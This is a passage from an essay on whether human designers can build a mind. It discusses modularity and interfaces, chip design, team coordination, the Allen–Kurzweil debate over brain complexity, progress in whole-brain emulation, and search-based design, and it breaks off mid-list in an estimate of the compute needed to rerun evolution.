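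This works only if the parts are nearly independent. Simon called such a system *near-decomposable*, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly, while the parts interact only weakly with one another. His example was a building whose rooms have well-insulated walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, temperatures even out within each room in hours, but take days to even out between rooms. Each room therefore behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run the other rooms affect it only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough.

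Grouping parts leaves a designer far fewer interactions to consider. A hundred cubicles make 4,950 pairs that might affect each other. If they form ten rooms of ten, there are 45 pairs of cubicles in each room and 45 pairs of rooms, or 495 in all. More importantly, nobody has to think about more than ten things at once. Adding another level makes the system ten times larger without raising that limit of ten. A fixed planning limit is therefore compatible with designs of almost any size, provided a designer can summarise each part briefly enough for work on the next level.

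### Interfaces, hidden detail and computer chips

Engineers provide that summary through an *interface*, which specifies what a part does and how to use it, but not how it works. A driver knows what the brake pedal does without understanding the hydraulics.

Choosing where to put the boundaries between modules takes skill. The computer scientist David Parnas showed this in 1972 with a small program that makes an index. It reads lines of text, rotates each line so that every word comes first in turn, and sorts the results. The obvious plan gives each step its own module, but every module then depends on how the computer stores the lines, and a programmer who changes the storage has to revise them all. Parnas instead designed each module to hide one design decision from the rest, so a change in storage affected only one module.

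An interface fails if it leaves out something that matters. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Engineers had reused guidance software from Ariane 4, and one calculation in it could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. The software had worked well on Ariane 4, but its interface left out the assumption that horizontal speed would stay low enough for the calculation to work.

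Computer chips are the clearest case of people designing something that none of them could hold in mind. Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and people drew the layout by hand. Nvidia's Blackwell processor, which the company announced in 2024, has 208 billion. Someone who looked at one transistor every second would need about 6,600 years to see them all. Designers manage this by working at a high level and leaving software to fill in the levels below:

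1. Architects decide what the main blocks of the chip will do and how they will exchange data.
2. Engineers describe the behaviour of each block in a hardware description language, which looks much like a programming language. One line might tell the chip to add two numbers and store the result at the next tick of its clock.
3. A synthesis program turns this text into a network of logic gates, choosing them from a library of small circuits whose transistors specialists have already arranged.
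4. A placement program decides where on the chip each of these circuits goes, and a routing program connects them with wires.
5. Other programs check that signals arrive in time, that a factory can make the layout, and that the layout still does what the engineers' text specified.

Designers have less to specify than the transistor count suggests, since a large part of any such chip consists of repeated memory cells and copies of the same processing units. Simon had pointed out that when a complex system repeats itself, its description can be much shorter than the system. His example was a square of 64 letters, which he described in 35 symbols.

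The placement program also does some of the kind of selection Ashby had in mind. Its programmers specify a score, based on measures such as total wire length and the delay along each path, and the program searches for arrangements that score well. The programmers can explain the score but may not be able to say why a particular gate ended up in a particular corner.

In 1993 Vinge worried that designers would find no way to automate such complex work. They have automated much of it, but their tools have not always kept up. In the late 1990s the industry consortium SEMATECH estimated that the number of transistors available on a chip was growing by 58% a year, while the number a single designer could handle was growing by 21%. Checking designs is also still hard. In a 2024 survey by Wilson Research Group for Siemens, only 14% of chip projects produced a working chip in the first version they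 manufactured. Separately designed blocks still interact in ways that their designers miss.

### What teams add and what they cost

If a system can be divided into parts, a different person can design each one, but the designers have to agree on how the parts fit together, which takes time. A group of *n* people contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs who might need to talk, so 5 people form 10 pairs, 50 form 1,225 and 500 form 124,750. Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system, used this formula in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) to explain why adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers also take up the time of the people who train them.

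Suppose that coordinating with each teammate takes 1% of a person's week, or about 25 minutes. In a team of *n*, everyone loses *n* − 1 percent of their time, so the team does *n* × (1 − (*n* − 1)/100) people's worth of work. This peaks at about 25 people's worth when the team has 50 members. With 101 members, nobody has any time left for other work.

Large organisations avoid this by not linking everybody. If the 50 people form ten groups of five, and one person from each group deals with the other groups, the number of links falls from 1,225 to 145. But this works only if the groups' tasks are nearly independent, which requires a product that can be divided in the same way. The computer scientist Melvin Conway proposed in 1968 that organisations also shape their products, producing designs that copy their own lines of communication. Alan MacCormack, Carliss Baldwin and John Rusnak tested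 this idea in 2012 by comparing software from tightly knit companies with similar software from scattered open-source volunteers. The volunteers' programs were more modular. In the most extreme pair, a change to one component could spread about eight times as widely in the company's program. The comparison involved only a few pairs of products, and it can't show whether scattered teams cause modular designs or modular designs make scattered teams possible.

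Brooks doubted that better tools would remove the main difficulty. In *No Silver Bullet* (1986) he divided the complexity of software into *accidental complexity*, which comes from the tools and languages programmers use, and *essential complexity*, which belongs to the problem itself. A tax program has to deal with every exemption in the tax code, whatever language it is written in. Brooks argued that removing all accidental work could not make programmers ten times as productive unless that work took up more than nine-tenths of their effort. He predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold gain within a decade.

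Brooks's distinction between essential and accidental complexity makes the planning objection more precise. Placing transistors by hand turned out to be accidental work, and software took it over. If most of the complexity of a mind is also accidental, tools or a learning process can supply it. If most of it is essential, people have to understand it and write it down. Brooks's arithmetic assumes that people do the essential work. It would not apply to a machine that could work out the requirements itself, although people might still have to review what it wrote.

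Each member of a team must also learn enough to be useful, and this becomes harder as knowledge accumulates. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009), the economist Benjamin Jones argued that new inventors must either study for longer to reach the frontier or master a narrower part of it, and that narrower specialists need larger teams. In American patent records from the last quarter of the twentieth century, he found that each decade inventors' average age at their first patent rose by about 0.6 years and average team size grew by about 17%. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields.

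Other causes could produce some of these trends. Longer waits for research posts would raise the age at which people start, and cheaper communication would enlarge teams. In 2016, Ajay Agrawal, Avi Goldfarb and Florenta Teodoridis found a way to separate the explanations. When the Soviet Union collapsed, much Soviet mathematics suddenly became available in the West. If accumulated knowledge makes people collaborate, collaboration should have grown most in the fields where Soviet mathematicians had been strongest. Collaboration did grow most in those fields, even though cheaper communication had reached every field.

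The burden of knowledge limits how much a designer can learn over a career, much as the planning limit restricts how much they can hold in mind at once. A designer can treat a colleague's speciality as a black box, but somebody has to know enough about both specialities to define the boundary between them. Better textbooks reduce the burden, as do new theories that make old knowledge unnecessary. Some writers conclude that the real designer of modern technology is civilisation as a whole.

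### More researchers for the same progress

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb collected data on research productivity that show how much effort all this takes in practice. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of some result, such as the number of transistors on a chip, divided by the research effort behind it. They measured effort by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, which gives an approximate number of researchers.

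Bloom and colleagues' best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The industry kept up roughly that pace for decades, but they found that doing so took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Research productivity in chips therefore fell by nearly 7% a year. They also found that research productivity declined in medicine and in work on crop yields, and they estimated that it halves about every 13 years across the American economy. In 2020 Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund reported declines among firms in Germany and China as well.

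Measured research productivity depends heavily on whether progress is counted in percentages. Doubling the 4004's transistor count meant adding 2,300 transistors, while doubling Blackwell's would mean adding 208 billion. Measured in transistors added per researcher, productivity has risen enormously. Economists use percentages because they want to explain steady exponential growth, but someone asking whether designers can handle more complexity than before could reasonably count transistors instead.

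Later work also disputes the conclusion for the whole economy. In *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), Teresa Fort and colleagues followed the patents of American firms over 46 years. They found that patents per researcher had increased, high-quality patenting showed little sign of general decline, and the link between patents and firms' growth was fairly stable. The slowdown came from the part of growth unrelated to patenting. Yoshiki Ando, James Bessen and Xiupeng Wang (2025) reported that returns to research in American manufacturing had risen sharply, but that rivals' inventions made each firm's own obsolete sooner. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may patent more of what they find. Still, these results make it hard to treat slow economic growth as direct evidence that invention has become harder.

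They don't affect the chip figures, which don't depend on economic growth. But the chip figures can't isolate the planning limit, because part of the extra effort went on physical problems that would be expensive for any designer, such as printing features only a few dozen atoms wide. On the whole, the figures fit the weak reading of the planning objection, that complexity makes progress slower or more expensive. The figures don't fit the strong reading well, because the industry kept finding the people it needed and the complexity of chips grew about as fast as before.

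### When the parts won't separate

All of these methods need a system that can be divided into parts. Simon acknowledged that near-decomposable systems are a tiny share of imaginable systems. He thought they were common in nature because evolution, like Hora, can build on stable intermediate forms, whereas a complex system without such forms would take too long to appear. But he also recognized that they may seem common because people mainly notice systems they can understand, and a complex system without a hierarchy might require more memory and calculation than people can manage. Halford's five-way problems are a small example of such a system.

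Even in systems that do divide into parts, the connections a designer ignores can matter. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers called the assumption of near-decomposability "a little optimistic", because connections that cut across the hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which researchers disclosed in 2018, involved an ignored connection of this kind. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next. The guesses affect how long later operations take, and a hostile program can measure those times to read another program's secrets. Interfaces between software and processors specified results but not timing, so for about two decades hardly anyone had treated timing as a connection between programs.

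People disagree about whether a mind divides into parts well enough for humans to design one. In most physical systems, things interact strongly only with their neighbours, which makes the parts easy to find. Simon himself noticed that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over long distances, so a brain need not follow this rule.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor took a middle position in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), arguing that perception and language comprehension depend on separate systems, each with little access to what the rest of the mind knows. For example, a visual illusion persists even after the viewer learns that it is an illusion. But he thought that general reasoning has no such divisions. When a person decides what to believe, anything they know might be relevant, and a fact about plants could in principle settle a question about the stars.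 If Fodor was right, general reasoning, which matters most for designing machines, is the least divided part of the mind.

Peter Carruthers, another philosopher, replied in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006) that the whole mind must consist of modules. He drew partly on Simon's argument, reasoning that evolution could hardly have improved one ability at a time if every change disturbed all the others. This is a reasonable argument for some separation, but it doesn't show how much. Evolution can tolerate many more side effects than an engineer who has to predict them, because natural selection removes the failures.

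Evidence from brains supports both sides. Some people lose the ability to recognise faces after a brain injury but can still recognise most other objects, which suggests that the two abilities use at least partly separate machinery. But in 2025 the International Brain Laboratory, a group of cooperating neuroscience laboratories, published recordings from more than 600,000 neurons in 139 mice making simple visual decisions. Signals related to the animals' movements and rewards appeared almost everywhere the researchers looked. Widespread signals don't prove that the brain's work is indivisible, because regions doing different work can receive the same signal. They do make it harder to find a part of the brain that someone could study or redesign alone.

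Designers could give a machine a structure that divides into parts more easily than the human mind does, provided that a mind with such a structure can also reason generally. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, among others, think people will have to understand the human mind first, and they expect this to get harder as research progresses. Simon's paper distinguishes a blueprint, which describes a finished object, from a recipe, which describes a process that produces it. Nobody could draw the blueprint of a mind whose parts all depend on one another, but a recipe for one might be short enough for people to write.

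## Whether building a mind requires understanding the brain

Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Greaves, a computer scientist, wrote *The Singularity Isn't Near* for *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. They were responding to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had forecast that machine intelligence would far surpass human intelligence by about 2045. Allen had founded a brain research institute in Seattle eight years earlier, and much of the article is about how hard the brain is to understand.

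### The complexity brake

The argument runs roughly as follows, according to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, a summary by a group that studies the future of AI:

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast hardware.
2. To get that software, people must understand the brain in detail, duplicate a brain, or create something equivalent from scratch.
3. None of these is likely by 2045.
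4. So human-level AI is unlikely by 2045.

Allen and Greaves doubted that people would understand the brain in time because of what they called the *complexity brake*. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they usually need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to describe it, so each further step takes more work. Allen and Greaves expected the brain to be an extreme case because they thought evolution and experience had refined each of its circuits individually, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors in regular arrays. The blog post *The Complexity Brake* reprints their conclusion that understanding the brain's structure "is getting harder as we learn more".

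They did not think that duplicating a brain would avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes their comparison with birds, in which a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight because the programmer also needs to know how the parts work together. They thought starting from scratch would be no easier. They described the AI programs of the time as brittle, since each did one narrow job and often gave nonsensical answers outside it, and they expected the complexity brake to slow AI research too.

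The brake describes a lot of science well, but Allen and Greaves gave no measure of it. AI Impacts pointed out that it is hard to derive a particular date from "progress is slow and there is far to go". Rising difficulty doesn't stop progress if effort rises with it, as the chip industry showed. New theories can also make a subject easier. One reader of *The Complexity Brake* objected that the world seemed hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it, and another replied that Newton had exposed complexity nobody knew was there. Both could be right, since planetary orbits became easy to calculate while physics as a whole kept growing. The question for someone who wants to build a mind is whether the useful part of brain science will become easier, as orbits did, or keep growing, as physics did.

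### How much design the genome contains

Kurzweil replied a week later. Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen seemed not to have read his book, but he also had an argument against the claim that every circuit in the brain is unique. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), another blog post, reprints it at length:

1. If every circuit had its own design, the design of the brain would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to describe.
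2. The genome contains the design of the brain, along with that of the rest of the body.
3. The genome holds only tens of millions of bytes once a computer has compressed its many repeated sequences.
4. So the brain's design is no larger than that, and most of its apparent complexity is repetition.

The comparison is roughly correct. The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters, each one of four possibilities, so it holds 2 bits per letter, or nearly 800 million bytes. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's estimate that compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes. The brain has 100 trillion connections, and identifying which of its 86 billion neurons each one leads to takes about 37 bits. A full list would therefore need about 460 trillion bytes, some nine million times the size of the compressed genome. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) also describes the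 wiring diagram as at least a million times larger than the genome.

The compressed figure is less certain. Kurzweil put it at 23 million bytes in Edge's *One Half an Argument* and at 30 to 100 million in a letter to Commentary. Any of these figures would support his argument, because teams of people already write programs that long. The source code of Linux, a widely used operating system, takes up more than 100 million bytes even after compression.

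The biologist PZ Myers had attacked the argument a year before Allen and Greaves wrote. If a small amount of information starts a process and later events add more, the initial amount does not limit the complexity of the result. Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that all the software that runs on it requires very little information. Myers accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but the neurons in those arrays differ in shape and connections in ways the genome does not specify. He argued that a brain of identical neurons would not work.

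Biologists also have a more general reason to avoid calling the genome a blueprint. Each part of a blueprint corresponds to a part of the product. Mitchell and Cheney (2024) explain in *The Genomic Code* that the genome has no such correspondence with the body, and does not contain enough information to specify the number, position and type of every cell. Instead, its sequences jointly influence which molecules bind to one another, and so make certain kinds of development likely. The genome is therefore closer to what Simon called a recipe, though it leaves most of the chemistry unstated. Kurzweil accepted much of this, and in his Edge article he described the genome as specifying processes that begin with randomness and then organise themselves.

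According to the inequality from algorithmic information theory, the shortest description of a particular adult brain can be no longer than the combined descriptions of the genome, the egg cell, the laws of chemistry, and everything that chance and experience later contributed. Chance and experience can contribute far more than the genome, so Myers was right that the genome doesn't limit the complexity of the finished brain. But designers may not have to supply those contributions. Identical twins have different wiring and both can think, so a designer could leave many details to chance. A machine could also get its own experience, as Kurzweil himself said.

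Even so, his conclusion was too strong. The genome can be a short description only because a living cell already supplies the chemistry to interpret it. Software engineers have no such cell, so they must reproduce its machinery or find a substitute. A short description can also be very hard to find. Evolution took billions of years to produce this one, though the process was not directed at that goal. The genome argument is therefore good evidence that the design of a mind can be short enough for people to write, but it doesn't show what that design is.

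### Whether complex systems are beyond engineering

Allen and Greaves thought that human-level AI was far off, but the philosopher Barry Smith and the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe think it is impossible. They published *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* in 2022, and their core argument is the same in the second edition (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025). According to the publisher's summary, they argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run inside a computer. In a University at Buffalo announcement, Smith said that getting past these barriers would take a revolution in mathematics more significant than the invention of calculus.

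Landgrebe and Smith call the brain a complex system because it constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings, its parts and their relations change, and its response to an event depends on its history. Having many parts would not be enough to make it complex in their sense. Astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead because the solar system keeps the same few bodies, which obey the same equations. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no set of equations can capture a complex system, and that a program that learns from past data will fail too, because the system will not keep producing the same kind of data.

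Even if Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model the brain, this rules out building a machine of equal intelligence only if builders need a mathematical model of what they are building. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Brains evolved without any model. Farmers bred sheepdogs that could work a flock long before anyone knew about genes, though they started from a working animal and only had to improve it. Aircraft designers still can't predict turbulent air in full detail, but they can predict lift and drag well enough, and they test the rest in wind tunnels. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that aircraft designers do have a model. But that model is partial, and Landgrebe and Smith would need to explain why a partial model can be enough for an aircraft but never for a mind.

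They could also reply that these examples are all physical things, and that software is different because a computer can only carry out mathematical operations. Computers are limited to such operations, but they can carry out ones that no person wrote down or understands. The first edition contained a chapter on why machines will not master human language. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported an experiment in which people held five-minute text conversations with a person and a program at the same time, then said which was the person. Participants judged the language model GPT-4.5 to be the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a character. Five minutes of chat is far from mastery of language, as Landgrebe and Smith can reasonably say, but GPT-4.5 did much better than one would expect if no program could hold a conversation.

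Their argument is stronger against copying a particular brain. Tiny errors in a weather model grow until the forecast is useless after about two weeks, and a simulated brain would probably diverge from its original in a similar way. But a weather model that no longer matches the real weather still produces realistic storms. A simulated brain could likewise stop predicting what its original would do and still think as well as the original did. How well it would think depends on how much the model leaves out, and researchers have to test this by experiment.

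### Copying a brain without understanding it

Someone can photocopy a book in a language they cannot read. Supporters of whole-brain emulation hope to treat the brain in a similar way. Kurzweil (2000) argued that a copyist would need to understand the brain's local processes, such as how a neuron responds to its inputs, but not how they add up to thought. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, used the same idea against Allen and Greaves the day after their article appeared. The procedure would have five steps:

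1. Preserve the brain chemically so that its fine structure stays in place.
2. Image all of it in enough detail to see *synapses*, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another.
3. Trace each neuron through the images to produce a wiring map, or *connectome*.
4. Assign properties to each cell and synapse, such as whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours, and how strongly.
5. Run the result on a computer, connected to a real or simulated body.

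Preservation is the most advanced of these. In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation awarded a prize to a team that had preserved a whole pig brain with its synapses visible under an electron microscope.

Imaging works too, but only on a small scale. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one of the best current electron microscopes would need 80 years to image a mouse brain and about 190,000 years to image a human one. Alternatively, soaking the tissue in a gel that swells it 16 to 24 times makes the synapses visible under ordinary light microscopes. With faster optics, that method might cut the time for a human brain to about 16,000 years for one microscope. These estimates are rough, and the author made many of them with the help of an AI system.

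Tracing has improved the most. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) puts the cost of the original worm connectome at about $16,500 per neuron. At that price, the fruit fly's 140,000 neurons would have cost $2.3 billion. Software now does most of the tracing, but people still have to correct it. For one cubic millimetre of human cortex, experts spent over 3.5 hours on each neuron they corrected. At that rate, correcting a whole human brain would take 300 billion hours.

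Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, surveyed how far each animal's wiring map and models had come:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Wiring map | What models have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | Complete, with about ten datasets | Reproduced basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | about 140,000 | Complete for a female brain and a male central nervous system | Predicted neural responses in feeding and grooming |
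| Mouse | about 70 million | One cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | Simulated detailed circuits in the cortex |
| Human | about 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of the temporal cortex | Tested whether supercomputers can run networks of this size |

In 1979 Francis Crick, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, gave the exact wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of brain as an example of an impossible request. The mouse map comes close to providing that diagram.

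The fly models show how much researchers can predict from a wiring map. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of nearly the whole fly brain with very simple neurons. Each neuron adds up its inputs, weighted by the number of synapses, and fires when the total passes a threshold. When the researchers switched on the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, as it does in a real fly. In the same year Janne Lappalainen and colleagues modelled part of the fly's visual system. They did not know the properties of individual cells, so they fixed the wiring and trained the unknown values until the network could detect motion. The model's cells then responded much as real ones do in experiments. If researchers know what task a circuit performs, they can fill some gaps in their knowledge of its cells without measuring or explaining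 each one.

To copy a brain, researchers must assign properties to its cells, and that step requires understanding how the brain works. Electron microscopes show shapes but not chemistry, so receptors that work differently can look the same. Stains can identify some proteins, but only a limited number at a time. Researchers also need recordings of living brains to check their models against. Zanichelli and colleagues found that nobody had yet recorded a whole brain neuron by neuron in any animal. Experimenters have recorded about half of the worm's neurons and covered about 80% of a zebrafish larva's brain, mostly too slowly to catch individual signals.

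The worm is good evidence for Allen and Greaves's point about birds. Biologists published a nearly complete map of its nervous system in 1986, but four decades later nobody has emulated it faithfully. The best simulation, BAAIWorm, has lifelike body movements, but it cannot learn because its synapses have fixed strengths. Most other models have the same limitation. Real synapses change over minutes and hours through chemical processes that depend on genes, hormones and sleep. Researchers can't easily measure these changes because the methods that show every synapse destroy the tissue, so they can capture it only once.

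Some results suggest that a copy need not be exact. The Carboncopies Foundation's *Advancing Research and Development for Whole Brain Emulation* describes a 2026 paper in *Science* by Lin and colleagues on mice put into a state like hibernation. The mice lost about half of the synapses in part of the brain, but their memories survived. This is encouraging if the surviving synapses store the memories, but less so if the memories depend on something that a wiring map leaves out.

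Forecasts for human brain emulation mostly point to the middle of the century or later. *How far are we from a human brain simulation*, from the Allen Institute, which Paul Allen founded, calls it a matter of when rather than if, and probably a few decades away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes an estimate of about a 50% chance by 2064 to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, who wrote the first detailed roadmap in 2008.

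### What a copied mind could do

A perfect copy of an engineer would be no better at design than the original, and it could match the original only if it could learn. A model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not do design work because it could not remember what it had tried that morning. A copied designer would therefore most need the processes behind learning and memory, which are also the ones neuroscientists understand least.

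If researchers solved that problem, they could try to run the copy faster or make more copies. Both would be expensive at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that one human emulation at normal speed would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of the AI chips that were standard in 2023. If each took 20,000, the post's projected stock of AI chips for the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulated people. UNESCO counted nearly nine million researchers worldwide in 2018, so this would be a small addition, even if all 2,000 were copies of one exceptional scientist. Computers will probably be much cheaper by the time anyone can emulate a human brain, and the number of emulations could then become large.

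Running copies of a mind faster, or running more of them, does not change the planning limit, so somebody would also have to change how the copy thinks. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that an emulated person could become very powerful through "fast, self-modified cognition". The speed would come from hardware, but the self-modification requires someone to know which of roughly a hundred trillion connections to alter. Copying a brain does not provide that knowledge, so the planning objection applies again.

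The problem would still be easier with the copy than with a living brain. Experimenters could save the copy, change it, test it and restore the saved version if the change did harm. That is trial and error rather than planning, and it could create many damaged minds able to suffer. Experimenters could also record every neuron at once and repeat an experiment from exactly the same starting point, which no neuroscientist can do with an animal. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* presents emulations mainly as experimental tools for studying how disease arises or how cognition forms. Allen and Greaves expected that people would have to understand the brain before they could copy it, but people might instead learn the larger principles of thought from the copy.

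### The 2011 forecast fifteen years later

Allen and Greaves have been right about neuroscience so far. Researchers have far better tools than in 2011 and complete neural maps of two small animals, but no theory of human thought that an engineer could build from. The ambitious projects of the period also support their view. In 2009 Henry Markram, who ran the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later spent about a billion euros over a decade on the Human Brain Project, which had related goals. An article on the State of Brain Emulation 2025 site credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says several of its original aims proved harder to reach than expected.

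They were also right that nobody would duplicate a human brain soon. Their forecast about building something equivalent from scratch has held up much less well. They wrote that advanced software would require "a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". Researchers have since trained large networks on data without any such understanding, and the resulting systems write programs, hold conversations and solve mathematical problems. They are far less narrow and brittle than the systems of 2011. They still do some things worse than people, so someone could argue that closing the remaining gap will require a theory of the brain, but Allen and Greaves gave no reason to think that such a theory would be needed only at that stage.

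Kurzweil did better on this point. He replied that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does similar things. He also expected brain scans to reveal methods that would speed AI up, but they have contributed little to the systems that followed. It is too early to judge either side's dates, since 2045 is nineteen years away and Allen and Greaves thought people would still be wondering about the singularity at the end of the century. But Allen and Greaves's inference from slow brain science to slow AI has already failed. The complexity brake, which slows attempts to explain a mind, slows attempts to build one only if the builders need that explanation first.

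## Search and selection in place of a plan

People can try many candidate designs and keep the ones that do well, and so find designs they could not have worked out and may be unable to explain. Ashby used his two-stage argument to show that a machine that selects this way can outdo its designer. In practice, the method's success depends on how many candidates the search has to test and how good the test is.

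### The loop and what people supply

Suppose someone wants to fit 26 circles of any size into a square with sides of length 1, without overlaps, so that the radii add up to as much as possible. Nobody has a formula for the best arrangement, but a program can find good ones like this:

1. Start with any arrangement that fits.
2. Make several copies and change each one slightly, by moving or resizing a few circles.
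3. Score every copy. If two circles overlap or a circle sticks out of the square, the score is zero. Otherwise it is the sum of the radii.
4. Keep the best few copies and discard the rest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the time or money runs out.

A person has to supply a space of options (all possible lists of positions and sizes), an evaluator (the scoring rule in step 3) and a search budget. They don't have to know what a good arrangement looks like, or why the winner scores higher than the others.

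The loop is useful here because checking an arrangement is much easier than finding one. There are 325 pairs of circles, and in each pair the centres must be at least as far apart as the sum of the radii. Another 104 comparisons show whether every circle is inside all four walls. A schoolchild could do all this with a calculator. But an arrangement has 78 numbers, and even if each could take only 100 values, there would be 10¹⁵⁶ possible arrangements. Most computer scientists believe that many problems are like this, with answers that are quick to check but very slow to find, though nobody has proved it.

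A design found by search can be hard to explain. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used search and selection on a reconfigurable chip to find a circuit that could distinguish a low tone from a high one. He had a working circuit after a few thousand rounds. Some of its cells had no connection to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when he held those cells fixed. It apparently relied on physical side effects that engineers normally try to eliminate.

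### How many tests a search needs

Trying every possibility takes far too long for anything complicated. In a 1956 essay reprinted in *Brains, Intelligence, Creativity, and Genius*, Ashby describes a design with 1,000 components and 100 options for each, which makes 100¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. Testing one per second would take about 3 × 10¹⁹⁹² years, and a machine that tested a million per microsecond would still need about 3 × 10¹⁹⁸⁰ years. But if each component can be tested separately, the search needs only 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 tests, which take a little over a day at one per second. Simon's safe with the clicking dials works on the same principle.

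Most real designs lie between these extremes. Suppose that the 1,000 components form equal groups, and that a test can judge a whole group but not the components within it:

| Components in each group | Tests needed | Time at one test per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 28 hours |
| 2 | 5 million | 58 days |
| 4 | 25 billion | about 800 years |
| 5 | 2 trillion | about 63,000 years |
| 10 | 10²² | about 300 trillion years |

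Exhaustive search therefore has much the same weakness as human planning. It handles many parts well but works badly when the parts interact.

Ashby described several ways to shorten a search. Searchers can work on a model instead of the real thing, as Le Verrier and Adams did when they located Neptune in months by calculation instead of scanning the sky with a telescope. They can use constraints, which reduce the number of possibilities. For example, four separate chair legs can move in 24 independent ways, but only 6 once they are part of a chair. Searchers can also use earlier knowledge to rule out whole regions of possibilities. Most importantly, if small changes to a design have small effects on its score, a search can move step by step towards better designs without testing everything in between. Ashby thought this was true of much of aircraft design but mostly not of chess, since moving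 a rook by one square can completely change the value of a position.

A step-by-step search can get stuck on a design that no small change improves, even though much better designs exist. To reduce this risk, many programs keep a varied collection of candidates as well as the current best.

In theory, as few as 6,600 or so tests could pick one combination out of 100¹⁰⁰⁰, if each test ruled out half of the remaining possibilities. Nobody has a general way to devise such tests, and Ashby concluded that the time a search actually takes depends on the problem.

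### Evolution as a search without a planner

Natural selection is a loop of this kind. Mutation and sexual reproduction produce variants, and the variants that leave more offspring become common. Natural selection produced the human brain without a plan, so the planning objection is wrong if it means that every complex system needs a plan. It is still an open question whether people have the resources to run a search that produces a mind.

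Chalmers and the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a more ambitious conclusion. They reasoned that if a blind process produced human intelligence, human engineers can probably do so before long. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, pointed out a gap in this argument. Intelligence might be so hard to evolve that it appears on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, but anyone who thinks about the question would still live on a planet where it had appeared. So the fact that we evolved does not by itself show that evolving intelligence is easy.

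Philosophers disagree about how to allow for this. Under the *self-indication assumption*, people should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. Extreme luck then becomes wildly improbable almost regardless of the biological evidence, and Shulman and Bostrom accepted that some people would object to such a strong conclusion. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if each of them were picked at random from all observers. The selection effect can then hide the difficulty of any step that led to humans, but not of steps on other branches of the tree of life.

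Once animals have simple nervous systems, abilities such as memory and tool use probably don't require extraordinary luck to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses have since evolved both abilities independently of us. Crows and elephants have also evolved considerable intelligence on separate branches. However, the nervous system itself appeared before those branches separated, and human-level intelligence has appeared only once, so either could have been a fluke.

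The timing of evolution limits how many unlikely steps intelligence could have required. If it required many steps that each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, the few planets where it evolved would tend to reach it just before they became uninhabitable. On Earth, it evolved with roughly a billion habitable years left. In a model by the economist Robin Hanson with seven such steps, only 21% of successful planets finish as early as Earth did. Shulman and Bostrom inferred that there were probably fewer than eight such steps, with at most one since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees.

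They also estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat the search in a year:

1. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, with up to 100,000 neurons each on a generous estimate. Adding other animals gives about 10²⁵ neurons alive at once.
2. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old. Compressing a billion years into one means simulating the equivalent of 10³⁴ neurons at once.
3. Simulating one neuron takes anywhere from about 1 to 10¹⁰ operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

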